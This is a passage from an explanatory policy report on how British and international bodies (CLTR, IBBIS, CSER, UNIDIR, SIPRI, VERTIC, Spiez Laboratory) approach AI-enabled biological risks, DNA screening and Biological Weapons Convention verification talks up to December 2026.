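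In discussing language models, Sandbrink divided tacit knowledge into kinds that AI might affect differently. A chatbot might explain the small, unwritten adjustments to a method or combine knowledge that normally belongs to several specialists, but it cannot give someone a steady hand with a pipette. Robots could later take over some of the manual work. He also pointed out that AI could make a project look easier than it is, so more people try and somebody eventually succeeds.

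In one exercise, students without scientific training had collected alarming information from chatbots within an hour, but he cautioned that nobody had given a comparison group the same task with only the internet. Design tools were still limited to fairly simple proteins, though he expected them to improve. He thought more predictable weapons might appeal to states that had previously found biological weapons too unreliable to use.

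Design tools have since improved a good deal. Moulange told 80,000 Hours about researchers who used a specialised model to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made the viruses and found that many worked. Trained scientists did this in a laboratory, which fits Sandbrink's view that such tools mostly extend what skilled people can do. CLTR also relied on the distinction between specialised tools and general models when it argued in 2024 that the two would need different measures.

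The boundary between the categories has held up less well. The CNTR Monitor, a German publication on arms control, added laboratory automation as a third category in 2024 and cautioned that the lines between the three are not sharp. Sandbrink had expected some of this, suggesting that language models might let people operate design tools in ordinary language, help them turn designs into physical material, or eventually outperform the specialised tools.

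The first of these is now happening, as AI agents operate biological tools for their users. Sandbrink's account of what each kind of AI contributes still makes sense, but we can no longer safely assume that only experts will use design tools. Testing a chatbot and a design tool separately could miss what they can do together. Users with a working agent must still make and test the design, so the practical benefit to a beginner could be small. The two categories are also little help in assessing the risk from the partly trained people who worry Moulange most.

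### What the Common Mechanism does

Sandbrink thought mandatory screening of DNA orders would be one of the most effective safeguards, because any biological design has to be made physically before it can hurt anyone. Millett's organization, IBBIS, works on this screening. NTI created IBBIS to strengthen biosecurity norms and develop practical tools, and now lists it among its past projects.

IBBIS's Common Mechanism is free screening software for companies that make DNA. Millett told the Lords Science and Technology Committee on 30 April 2024 that it would launch the following week. The software compares an order with databases of known dangerous sequences and flags any worrying match. Someone with the right expertise then has to decide whether the match is a concern, and the company still has to check the customer.

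Millett said the tool was also meant for companies that did not want to share their customers' orders with outsiders. He argued that once anyone could screen for free, it would be easier to expose suppliers willing to sell dangerous DNA to anybody, and to "remove the excuses for not screening".

But companies can still decline to use a free tool. The tool also has to keep up with AI, since Sandbrink expected that comparing orders with known threats would become less reliable as design tools improved. He wanted future screening software to predict protein structures and compare them with those of known harmful agents. Rose told the Lords that another approach, screening sequences by function instead of matching them to a list, was still technically difficult.

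### Useful posts or one school of thought?

The closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) says the institute inspired a "vibrant ecosystem" of organizations, and there is some truth in this. One former FHI researcher builds screening tools, another advises ministers and a third funds research, so their knowledge is probably more useful to governments than it was in a philosophy faculty. Not all of that knowledge came from FHI. Nelson had been a public-health doctor in Australia, and Millett knew the Biological Weapons Convention long before he came to Oxford.

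Another reasonable concern is that people with the same outlook now advise governments from several organizations. Open Philanthropy helped fund Millett's post at FHI, Sandbrink's doctoral research and much of CLTR's work. Snyder-Beattie, FHI's former research director, now leads Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, and he still thinks engineered pandemics could plausibly cause extinction, as he told 80,000 Hours. Organizations that rely on a funder like this have some reason to avoid challenging its priorities, even if nobody asks them to.

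The evidence that this group dominates the advisory seats is weaker. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who comes from the disarmament tradition, also sits on the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council. FHI researchers led *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons*, a submission by Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues to a parliamentary inquiry announced in 2019, but only four of its 15 authors listed FHI as an affiliation. The others included a police trainer and several academics from elsewhere.

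The stronger concern is therefore about money and shared assumptions. CLTR, IBBIS and Coefficient Giving are separate organizations that do different work, but a minister who consulted all three could hear from three former FHI colleagues. They might well disagree about policy but agree that the worst case deserves the most attention.

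## How Cambridge's existential-risk centre approaches AI and biology

Researchers at CSER, the Cambridge centre, also worry about the worst case, but they seldom treat AI as a separate subject. They see AI as one of several things changing biological engineering, along with cheaper DNA, laboratory robots and military funding. They want to govern the whole practice of research, through the law but also through what students learn, what scientists expect of each other and which institutions monitor new technology.

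Many of the risks that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies are speculative and may take decades to appear. CSER nevertheless argues for acting now, while scientists and regulators are still settling the rules and habits of AI and biology. People can most easily influence a technology when they know least about where it is going. CSER's researchers try to reduce this difficulty with horizon scanning, a structured way of asking experts what developments they expect.

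### How a horizon scan works

In a horizon scan, a varied group of people look for developments that could matter a great deal but have had little attention. CSER often works on horizon scans with BioRISC, a biosecurity initiative that St Catharine's College in Cambridge launched in 2019.

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) describes a four-step exercise with 38 participants from six continents. About 60 per cent were natural scientists, and the rest came from the social sciences and humanities. Nelson and Millett, both then at FHI in Oxford, were among the co-authors.

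1. **Collecting.** Each participant submitted two to five issues that they thought novel, plausible and important. The organizers merged the duplicates, which left 83.
2. **Scoring.** Participants privately gave every issue a score of up to 1,000 and noted whether they had heard of it before. The 41 issues with the highest average scores, after an adjustment, went forward.
3. **Discussion.** At least two "cynics" researched each issue in advance. In October 2019, 25 of the participants met in Cambridge and spent about ten minutes on each one. The person who had proposed an issue had to stay silent until three others had spoken.
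4. **Rescoring.** After each discussion the participants scored the issue again, still anonymously. The top 20 made the final list.

The adjustment stops people who give unusually high or widely spread scores from having too much influence. From each score, the organizers subtract that participant's average, then divide the result by the participant's standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores vary. If one participant has an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and another has an average of 650 and a standard deviation of 50, a 700 from the first counts the same as a 750 from the second, because both are two standard deviations above that person's average.

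Issues also have to be similar in scope. For an earlier scan, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (2017), Wintle, Boehm and colleagues told participants that "dual-use research" was too broad, a single meeting about one type of experiment was too narrow, and changes in the regulation of that type of experiment were about right.

The 2020 organizers added devil's advocates. They secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues and two others to argue against the majority view at the workshop. Four of the first pair's issues reached the final 20.

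Discussion seems to have made a large difference, since 11 of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that people changed their minds. Some of the change may instead be due to a smaller group of voters, because 13 of the original 38 participants missed the workshop and did not vote again. The scan also found fewer surprises than its name suggests. On average, 69 per cent of participants had already heard of each issue on the final list.

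Kemp and colleagues accept that a careful procedure can make subjective opinions look more certain than they are, which is partly why they left the final 20 unranked. They also acknowledge that industry and policymakers were under-represented. In the method's favour, they cite a review that found a similar long-term exercise in health had been accurate on 14 of 18 issues.

### What the scans found about AI

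AI appears in both scans, but mostly as part of other topics. In 2017, Wintle and colleagues expected automated design to become important within five to ten years. AI-based software would design and analyse experiments, and technicians or robots would carry them out. Fewer people would need specialist skills, which the group saw mainly as an opportunity for countries with little biotechnology of their own. They also wanted better information security for "cloud labs", automated laboratories that customers use remotely.

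The 2020 group expected machine learning to transform protein design within five years and warned that this would also make deliberate misuse easier. They returned to cloud labs with a different concern, that a laboratory may run an experiment without asking why the customer wants it. Workshop participants also discussed the merging of biology with AI and other fields, but judged it too general to count as an issue. Kemp and colleagues suggested that later scans could study AI and bioengineering together.

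These forecasts have held up fairly well, since protein-design tools have improved a lot and AI agents can now run biological software. But neither list has an entry on language models, a large omission given that chatbots were at the centre of the debate by 2023. The participants mostly studied or worked with biotechnology, so they were probably better placed to notice AI that was changing their own field than a general-purpose product from outside it.

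CSER and BioRISC have also used this kind of exercise to advise Britain directly. In summer 2019, 41 experts from universities, industry and government considered 450 questions about the country's biological security, according to *Experts 'scan horizon' to help prepare governments for next major biosecurity threat* (2021). They published the 80 they thought most important.

### The 2022 submission to the Cabinet Office

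Eleven researchers from CSER, BioRISC and three other universities advised the government while it was revising its 2018 Biological Security Strategy. The main recommendations in *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022) were a national coordinating body, a larger role for academics and civil society, better education in biosecurity and ethics, and a strategy that took account of climate change and environmental damage.

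They wanted the coordinating body because Britain had no single institution to lead on biological security. A parliamentary committee had already proposed a national centre, and the government had not accepted the idea. Hobson and colleagues suggested a body with five parts:

- a steering committee
- an office for administration and reports
- a group to develop policy on assessing biological research
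- working groups on particular technologies, which could change over time
- an office for education and for contact with industry and researchers

The changing working groups reflect the submission's main argument that "a static rulebook will quickly become redundant". People who do the research are often the first to see where it might lead, so the submission called for them to help write the policy and keep revising it. They included amateur biologists, whom officials tend to regard as a hazard. The amateurs' only formal contact with British policy seemed to be registering with the Health and Safety Executive, yet some members of the wider amateur community had written their own safety and security manual.

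On education, Hobson and colleagues relied on a draft World Health Organization framework that described a basic lack of awareness among scientists that others could misuse their work. They admitted that no large survey confirmed this, though many smaller projects suggested the same. They thought teaching Britain's many thousands of life scientists about this risk would take far more money than anyone had planned to spend.

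An ethics course is unlikely to deter someone who already wants to kill people, but it might help that person's colleagues recognise odd behaviour. Moulange at CLTR also counts on colleagues' suspicion as a defence. The course could also make honest scientists think before publishing something dangerous.

The submission, which predates ChatGPT by eight months, barely mentions AI outside a list of fields that are merging with biology. But some of its advice would apply to AI. Hobson and colleagues wanted developers and buyers to assess the risks of a new technology at the earliest stage, and somebody to remain accountable for high-technology systems throughout their life.

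Several of the proposals would also have created work for researchers like the authors, who recommended their own horizon-scanning methods and offered to review progress since 2018. They may well have been the right people to do it, but they gave little evidence that scans or courses reduce the chance of an attack.

### What the Cambridge article concedes

*Understanding AI-enabled biological threats: hype, hazard and governance*, an article on the university's engineering-biology website, is a more recent account of CSER's thinking on AI. Sundaram is the only person quoted and appears to be the author. The article is undated, but it cites an American report from March 2025, so it is no older than that.

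Sundaram concedes much to sceptics, noting that people tend to credit AI with "near-magical qualities" and that assessments of language models range from serious alarm to the view that they add little to an internet search. The March 2025 report by the US National Academies concluded that existing AI tools could not modify or create pathogens, and that no known datasets could train a tool to do so. Sundaram is also cautious about a well-known 2022 paper in which a drug-discovery model proposed toxic chemicals, because many toxins were already known and the model did not account for whether the proposed chemicals would be stable.

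The National Academies found that current or near-term AI tools could help design biological molecules, including toxins. In a RAND exercise, language models provided useful guidance and context for planning an attack, but no detailed instructions for making a weapon. Sundaram concludes that AI may not transform the danger but could weaken the barrier posed by the need for tacit knowledge.

The conclusion about tacit knowledge is plausible, but the RAND exercise supports it only weakly because the exercise tested planning, not laboratory skill. Sundaram also cites the same study as an example of language models performing much like an internet search. The National Academies' view of what AI could do with viruses is also out of date. Researchers have since used a specialised model to design working viruses, although these infect bacteria, not people.

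In its other recent work on the subject, CSER seems mostly to have brought people together. Its seminars covered technical questions, national evaluations of AI and options for international governance. The National Academy of Medicine (2026) listed Sundaram among the opening speakers at an August workshop on AI and biology. It also put Brett Edwards of the University of Bath, a co-author of the 2022 submission, on a panel about real-world attackers and the constraints they face. CSER's September conference was to focus on governance and include sessions on AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026*.

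### How CSER differs from CLTR

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and CLTR agree on a lot. Hobson and colleagues endorsed the idea of a National Centre for Biosecurity, which CLTR had supported in *Future Proof*, a report CSER lists among its resources. In a joint response to the 2023 strategy, the two organizations asked for measurable targets, careful regulatory standards and access to a wider range of experts.

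*Future Proof* described a centre that would prevent and prepare for large-scale threats, while Hobson and colleagues put more emphasis on involving people outside government and continuously assessing new technology. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience sorts AI tools for biology by what they can do, partly to find points where a government could intervene. CSER's researchers focus more on the scientists who build and use these tools, and on who funds the work.

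That interest in funding has led the centre's researchers to study armed forces closely. Wintle and colleagues reported that DARPA, the American military's research agency, provided almost 60 per cent of US funding for synthetic biology in 2014. They feared that a country preparing to defend itself against engineered organisms might create the capabilities it was worried about, and so alarm its rivals. Screening DNA orders, one of CLTR's main policies, is little help against state programmes.

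The 20 issues in the 2020 scan also included philanthropy, which Kemp and colleagues thought could steer research with less accountability than public funding. This concern is awkward for the centre because it relies on donors.

CSER's emphasis on professional norms has a practical advantage for AI-enabled biological tools. Many of the developers are academics, and a British law would not apply to those abroad. Journals, funders and conferences can spread norms across borders. But norms are easier to ignore than laws, and academics currently have good career reasons to publish everything.

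### Where to begin

If education, laboratory culture, military funding and climate change all matter, it is hard for a minister to know which to address first, and officials could spend years setting up committees while AI tools improve.

Hobson and colleagues proposed three initial tasks for the coordinating body: developing policy and good practice for assessing security risks throughout a research project, building links with academics and civil society, and introducing better education. These are reasonable first tasks for an institution, but an official could not use them to decide what to do about a particular AI model. CLTR's 2024 recommendations were easier to act on because each gave a specific job to a named public body.

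A research funder could make the first of CSER's tasks just as specific by asking applicants who plan to train a biological AI tool how somebody might misuse it, and asking again before they release it. Moulange wants developers of the most advanced tools to make much the same two checks. A funder could require these checks as a grant condition without waiting for a new national body.

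## Why disarmament researchers look to the Biological Weapons Convention

Disarmament researchers start with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) because it already bans every biological weapon, however it is designed. They see AI mainly as a test of whether the treaty can keep up with science. They want its members to get regular scientific advice, report properly on their own laboratories and eventually accept some way of checking each other's compliance. UNIDIR in Geneva, SIPRI in Stockholm and VERTIC, a London non-profit that specialises in verification, each work on part of this.

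Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, points out in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons have not become widespread, though many people feared they would, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. That is hard to prove, since governments also have other reasons to avoid these weapons, which are unreliable and can infect the side that uses them. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. Still, under the treaty, almost every government has publicly given up these weapons. According to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter by Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, bringing the membership to 190.

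AI is only one of the pressures on the treaty. In a UNIDIR commentary, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel.

### Why the treaty still has no verification

In the 1990s, BWC members began negotiating a legally binding protocol that would have added verification. The talks stopped in 2001 after the United States indicated it could not accept any likely result. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), several delegations wanted to continue without the Americans, but decisions required consensus.

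At their five-yearly review conference in 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with 60 days of meetings over four years. Its seven topics include verification, scientific developments and national laws. In a primer for the new talks, UNIDIR (2023) called them the first formal discussion of verification in the BWC for 20 years.

UNIDIR's James Revill found the early meetings encouraging. In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (2024), he reported that delegates talked constructively about verification in December 2023 despite the earlier failure. They also recognized improvements since the 1990s in some useful techniques, including microbial forensics, which helps investigators trace where a microbe came from, and the analysis of public information. Governments were still unwilling to accept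 all the verification that the technology made possible.

That gap has proved hard to close. The December 2025 session was supposed to adopt a final report, but delegates got only to page 21 of a 29-page draft and agreed on about half the text. They met again in February 2026, and by the end of the August session they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text.

This percentage makes the talks look closer to success than they may be. Delegates accept each paragraph assuming they will later accept the whole report, so if the report fails, no government has to stand by any of it. They also left some of the hardest questions until last. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over exports. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, which the treaty promises,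 while others want to keep the right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

Delegations also disagree about whether every future body under the treaty should work by consensus, which opponents say gives each state a veto. CBW Events reports that most delegations broadly support the draft and that Iran and Russia have raised the objections in recent sessions. The United States has also held out on some points. In August it was the only delegation that did not join a compromise on how the choice of scientific experts should reflect geography and gender.

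Even a successful report would lead to more talks, not inspections. The chair's October 2025 version, *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group, 2025), recommends creating another group to develop verification measures. That group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and remote checks, and ways to investigate accusations. It would normally report to the review conference after next, in 2032, so nobody can sensibly rely on BWC verification to deal with the AI models of the next few years.

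The final session opened on 7 December 2026 and, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), runs until 11 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The annual meeting of treaty members follows on 14–16 December, so it is too early to know whether the four years of work will produce an agreed report.

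Failure would probably damage more than the verification talks. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 review conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode. Some delegates have privately wondered about moving the work to another forum. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as the obvious choice.

### UNIDIR and the case for a scientific advisory body

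UNIDIR has focused on helping diplomats understand the science. It runs online technical briefs with the BWC's Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that serves the treaty. *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the briefs' purpose as turning complicated technical trends into policy options that negotiators can use.

The briefing of 26 November 2025 covered AI tools for designing molecules and engineering organisms. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) lists four speakers, including Cassidy Nelson of CLTR and Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe. They discussed the tools' capabilities, possible misuse and government responses, and made recommendations. The disarmament researchers were therefore getting some of their advice on AI from people who also advise British ministers.

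The brief of 5 February 2026 covered the most advanced AI, including general-purpose systems. Friederike Grosse-Holz of the EU AI Office spoke alongside Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute and Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), the session paired each problem with a practical response. It considered whether governments could regulate AI according to risk and anticipate problems without holding back peaceful biology in poorer countries.

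These briefs inform the diplomats who attend but do not bind them. They also depend on the same diplomats staying in Geneva. In February 2026, Guthrie noticed that only a handful of government speakers had been through the pre-2022 effort to explain how scientific advice works (CBW Events, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026). The others who had been through it had moved to new postings, as diplomats do every few years.

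A permanent advisory body would be less vulnerable to this turnover. Scientists tried out the idea in February 2024, when 38 participants from 32 countries met in Trieste to simulate a meeting of such a body, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *A Proof-of-Concept Exercise* (2024). They considered how AI might affect biosecurity and international cooperation under the BWC.

The design now under negotiation combines two groups. A Review Group, open to every treaty member, would report to governments each year and compile its findings for the review conference every five years. A smaller Reporting Committee of experts would do more of the technical work. Temporary groups could also study particular subjects, which would suit fast-moving ones such as AI-enabled biological tools.

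In August 2026, UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit asked people from existing scientific bodies how to choose members and handle disagreement. UNIDIR (2026) reports that one model was the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The board's 25 members serve rotating terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The board informally balances its membership by region and gender.

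BWC negotiators have long agreed that the treaty's experts should also serve as individuals, but they have struggled to decide how to protect that independence. In August they could not agree on what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest, or whether the government that nominated the expert shares the blame. Guthrie, who has made conflict-of-interest declarations as an adviser, thinks people already take them seriously because hiding a conflict can damage an expert's reputation and future funding. That may be true of a university scientist, but it is less reassuring when an expert's career depends on the government.

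UNIDIR reports speakers saying that a final report can legitimately record dissenting views, and that this is often more useful. For example, experts disagree about how much AI chatbots help novices, and a text they could all sign might say only that the risk deserves attention. A diplomat reading a majority view with a reasoned dissent would learn what the experts disagree about and which new evidence might settle it. However, a government could quote the dissent to dismiss an unwelcome finding, or nominate an expert who will reliably dissent. Publishing the dissenters' reasons along with their conclusions would help.

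The participants also agreed that the body should only advise. They thought scientific findings made a difference only after someone had explained them to diplomats, for example in short briefs and informal meetings.

When an advisory body starts may matter as much as who sits on it. The chair of the working group told delegates in August that they might need to let the 2027 review conference put some decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise, those decisions might not take effect until 2032. An advisory body that started then would have missed most of the period in which governments are deciding how to regulate AI.

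### SIPRI on how AI could help the treaty

SIPRI has looked for ways AI could make existing rules work better. Its March 2026 report, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley), examines laboratory monitoring, export controls and treaty reporting. It also covers blockchain and similar shared records, which can show when someone created or altered a document.

AI monitoring of laboratories builds on records that many of them already keep in a laboratory information management system, a database that logs what happens in a laboratory and when. The AI could draw on data about stocks of biological material, the use of chemical supplies, sequencing runs, staff access and the condition of equipment. The software learns the usual pattern and flags departures from it, such as unexpected withdrawals of samples or supplies used in amounts that do not fit the approved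 work.

SIPRI's Smith and colleagues want a person to decide whether a flag means that somebody has broken a rule. Laboratory staff could use the flags to correct mistakes in their records before an inspection, and a national regulator could use them to decide which laboratories or periods to examine more closely. This would help because inspections are occasional, and inspectors now spend a lot of time comparing records from different systems by hand.

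The monitor's results depend on the quality of the records, and a model trained on small or incomplete datasets may misidentify what a laboratory is doing. An official may also be unable to explain why the software flagged a laboratory, which makes it hard for the laboratory to respond.

False alarms are another problem, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 entries in a week and five of them deserve a second look. If the software catches four of the five but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, the regulator gets about 104 flags, of which only four matter. People who check 100 harmless entries every week may stop checking carefully.

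The monitor also works only where a laboratory keeps the records and lets someone see them. It could help a responsible government notice carelessness, or perhaps unusual behaviour by an employee. It would do very little about a government running a secret programme, because that government would control both the laboratory and the regulator. SIPRI fairly presents it as support for national oversight, not as a way to catch states cheating.

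Most of the evidence comes from other industries. Drug manufacturers already use AI to predict equipment faults and watch for unusual readings. Companies that sell laboratory software advertise similar features, but SIPRI's Smith and colleagues treat these announcements as a sign of where the market is going, not as proof that laboratories use the features for oversight.

Export controls offer a more immediate use for AI, which could suggest to officials and exporters whether an item is on the long lists of controlled goods, software and technology. But general chatbots often get this wrong when given the law and a product description, because the lists contain many layers of conditions and exceptions. These errors can delay harmless trade or let a sensitive item leave without a licence.

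Some companies and research institutes are building tools that ask researchers questions and send difficult cases to a specialist. Governments have also started cautiously. A South Korean agency uses AI for the initial classification of nuclear items, and Australia's defence department has a chatbot that explains export law but warns users that it may be wrong. AI could also identify routine exports that qualify for a simpler licence, giving officials more time for the doubtful ones. A licensing official would still make the final decision in each case.

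The third use deals with the reports that states send to show they are keeping their promises. The BWC invites every member to submit a yearly form, known as a confidence-building measure, on matters such as its laboratories, vaccine production and disease outbreaks. Many do not. SIPRI's Smith and colleagues give these figures for the 189 members at the time:

| Reporting record | Members | Share |
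|---|---|---|
| Every year since 2020 | 60 | 32% |
| In some years since 2020 | 76 | 40% |
| Not since 2020, but at least once before | 18 | 9.5% |
| Never, since the forms began in 1987 | 35 | 19% |

The report attributes most of the gaps to a lack of staff and continuity rather than political resistance. The information is spread across several ministries, and the official who knew where to find it may have left. A language model could extract the relevant facts from old reports, laws and licensing records, flag contradictions between this year's form and last year's, and write a draft for an official to check. As of March 2026, no state was known to be using AI this way.

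This looks like the easiest of the three uses to justify. A mistake in a draft is usually easy to correct, and fuller reports would make states easier to compare. But a government that cannot spare one person to fill in a form may also lack good digital records, which is why SIPRI wants technical assistance under the treaty to cover digital systems and skills. Officials might also sign reports they no longer understand, and since nobody verifies the forms, a well-written one could still be false.

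### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Donald Trump promised the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". American diplomats then encouraged other countries at the UN to join.

In principle, AI could search satellite images, scientific papers, other public information and member states' own reports for inconsistencies. SIPRI's Smith and colleagues doubt this would be enough to identify a violation. Much of the data is incomplete or easy to misinterpret, and peaceful and prohibited research often look the same.

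It is also unclear what would happen after the software flagged a site. Suppose the site was a vaccine factory, and its government said the factory was only changing products. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, another member could request an inspection. The BWC has no inspectors and no agreed procedure for testing the software's conclusion, so governments could end up arguing about the software as well as the factory. Rivals of the United States would have an obvious reason to distrust a system that Washington had designed.

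American researchers have suggested more modest versions. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification system that members have not agreed to, but could build trust by improving how members collect and compare information. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, see AI as an aid to analysts and want specially built systems that others can audit, with people making the serious decisions about compliance.

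The German project VERIBIO is testing a much narrower idea. Researchers at two Hamburg universities are using AI to learn the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process. A deviation might mean that somebody has replaced the strain with one that makes a harmful agent. The researchers also want to protect the company's confidential information, a persistent worry in verification talks. The method seems more promising than searching the whole internet for suspicious activity, because the software can compare the process with a known normal pattern. However, it is still at an early stage, and monitors would need access to the factory.

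SIPRI's Smith and colleagues found that, as of March 2026, AI verification had not moved beyond exploratory discussion in the BWC. The US position in the working group has not clarified what the proposal would involve. In August, the US delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification. A voluntary AI system might still be useful, but the states that worried others most could stay out of it.

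### What VERTIC contributes

VERTIC works on verification and national laws more generally, and appears to have published very little on AI and biological weapons. The July 2025 issue of its magazine leads with VERTIC's *A tale of two anniversaries and the future of biological weapons control* (2025) and includes a comparison of proposals for a permanent BWC organization, but none of its article titles mention AI. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists a 2023 VERTIC paper on the results of the last review conference and what they meant for national implementation.

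VERTIC's most relevant recent project is with King's College London, and UNIDIR described it in September 2026. The researchers borrowed a method from nuclear inspectors, who map the routes a state might take to a bomb and the signs each route would leave. They applied it to imaginary biological weapons programmes, then asked which signs different kinds of monitoring would pick up. They found important gaps in what the BWC's existing reporting forms would reveal.

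The project's method would suit AI, although the project was not about it. Researchers could ask whether AI removes a sign that inspectors might otherwise see, for example by reducing the number of specialists a team needs, or leaves the later physical stages largely unchanged. The answers would give negotiators a better reason to choose one verification measure over another than a general warning that AI is changing biology. Researchers could also weigh what each measure would cost and how much it would intrude on legitimate work.

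### Can a treaty between states deal with companies and individuals?

The most obvious objection to relying on the BWC is that only governments are parties to it, while much of the concern about AI is about private individuals and the companies whose models they use.

The researchers reply that the treaty applies to these people through national law. Article IV requires each member to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons activity on its territory. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 also requires states to use domestic laws, enforcement and export controls to stop non-state actors from acquiring such weapons. A country that punishes private weapons work, licenses dangerous laboratories or requires DNA suppliers to screen their customers can therefore be carrying out its international obligations.

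This is a good legal answer but less convincing in practice. Governments have wide freedom to decide which measures are necessary, and the BWC has no inspectors to tell them they have done too little. Reporting under Resolution 1540 has the same weakness. Of 193 UN members, 185 had filed the compulsory first report by 2022, but only 124 had sent more information and 38 had submitted an action plan.

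The proposed reforms would not change this much. The BWC Working Group draft of October 2025 said states should develop national measures against the misuse of biology arising from "emerging and converging technologies", a phrase broad enough to include AI. It also said states should be encouraged to update their laws on dual-use technology and to promote high safety and security standards in private laboratories. A government could accept all of this without placing any new duty on AI developers.

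UNIDIR says that states can no longer achieve biological disarmament alone, and has asked scientists, companies and others what they could contribute. At its August 2026 event, speakers suggested that practical tools could help governments carry out Article IV, including IBBIS's free screening software and RAND's risk index for AI-enabled biological tools. This work brings the disarmament researchers closer to CLTR, which also wants better screening and more attention to the riskiest tools.

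The case for the Biological Weapons Convention is stronger when the possible attacker is a government. DNA screening does little to stop states, and an AI company's safeguards matter less to a state that can train its own model. The treaty at least gives other governments grounds to object to a state weapons programme, though it cannot yet help them find one.

The treaty's influence on companies depends almost entirely on what governments choose to do at home. Grosse-Holz was at the February brief, for example, but the EU AI Office gets its authority over model providers from European law, not from the BWC.

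## How the Spiez conferences brought AI into chemical and biological arms control

AI entered discussions of the chemical and biological weapons treaties partly through a small conference in the Swiss town of Spiez. Scientists, companies and arms control officials have met there since 2014, usually every two years, to discuss which new techniques might affect the treaties. In 2021 an American drug company told them that its software for finding medicines could also propose poisons. People have cited that result since, often as evidence about biological weapons, although the experiment dealt only with chemicals.

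### The laboratory and its conferences

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's protection institute, has practical experience of suspected attacks. The laboratory's *United Nations Secretary-General's Mechanism (UNSGM)* describes its role in the UN's arrangement for investigating alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. Spiez is one of the laboratories governments have nominated to analyse samples, and it supplies experts for the investigating teams.

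The Swiss government started the conferences because chemistry and biology were becoming harder to separate, a trend specialists call "convergence". Companies use enzymes and living cells to make chemicals, and chemists build biological molecules such as DNA. This overlap is awkward for arms control because chemical and biological weapons fall under separate treaties, each with its own diplomats and experts.

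Those experts had discussed convergence for some years. BWC Meeting of States Parties (2012) lists workshops in Zagreb in 2007 and Spiez in February 2012, both held to prepare for reviews of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). In 2013 Stefan Mogl, the laboratory's head of chemistry, suggested a structured process for monitoring convergence, possibly both inside and outside the treaty bodies. The Spiez CONVERGENCE conference series began the following year.

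Spiez Laboratory runs the conferences with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, with support from the Swiss foreign and defence ministries. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) reviews the series from the organizers' side. The organizers choose topics and speakers by how much the research could affect chemical and biological weapons treaties. Speakers come from universities, start-ups and multinational companies, and the audience includes officials who work on weapons control. Attendance is by invitation only. British officials have also taken part. *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2016* (Schmidt and Mogl) lists John Walker of the Foreign Office as a session chair and James Revill, now at UNIDIR, among the people who wrote up the discussions.

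Spiez Laboratory published a report of 41 to 48 pages after each of the first five conferences, according to its *Spiez CONVERGENCE*. The laboratory was responsible for the content of the 2016 report, which did not represent an official Swiss position. That probably made it easier to write frankly, but it also meant no government had to defend the findings.

The findings reach diplomats more easily in chemical arms control than in biological. The 2018 conference ended on 14 September, and on 23 November Mogl and a colleague presented its results to diplomats at the CWC's review conference. The CWC also has a permanent scientific advisory board. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are still negotiating over a comparable body, so some government has to choose to take up a warning about biology.

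### How AI moved up the agenda

The 2014 conference covered chemistry that makes biological material, biology that makes chemicals, and the technologies that help with both. By 2016 the list of topics included "big data" but not AI. Participants that year spent a session on tacit knowledge. They thought a lack of it would hold back terrorists and other non-state actors but would not prevent crude weapons. They also warned policymakers to be wary of hype and to keep their responses proportionate.

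AI had its own heading in the 2018 results. In *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018*, Mogl and Schmidt (2018) told the diplomats that machine learning could predict how well chemical reactions would work and suggest structures with improved properties, but that it needed a lot of data and computing power. They added that reliable safeguards had to be found and put into practice, but did not say who should do this or how.

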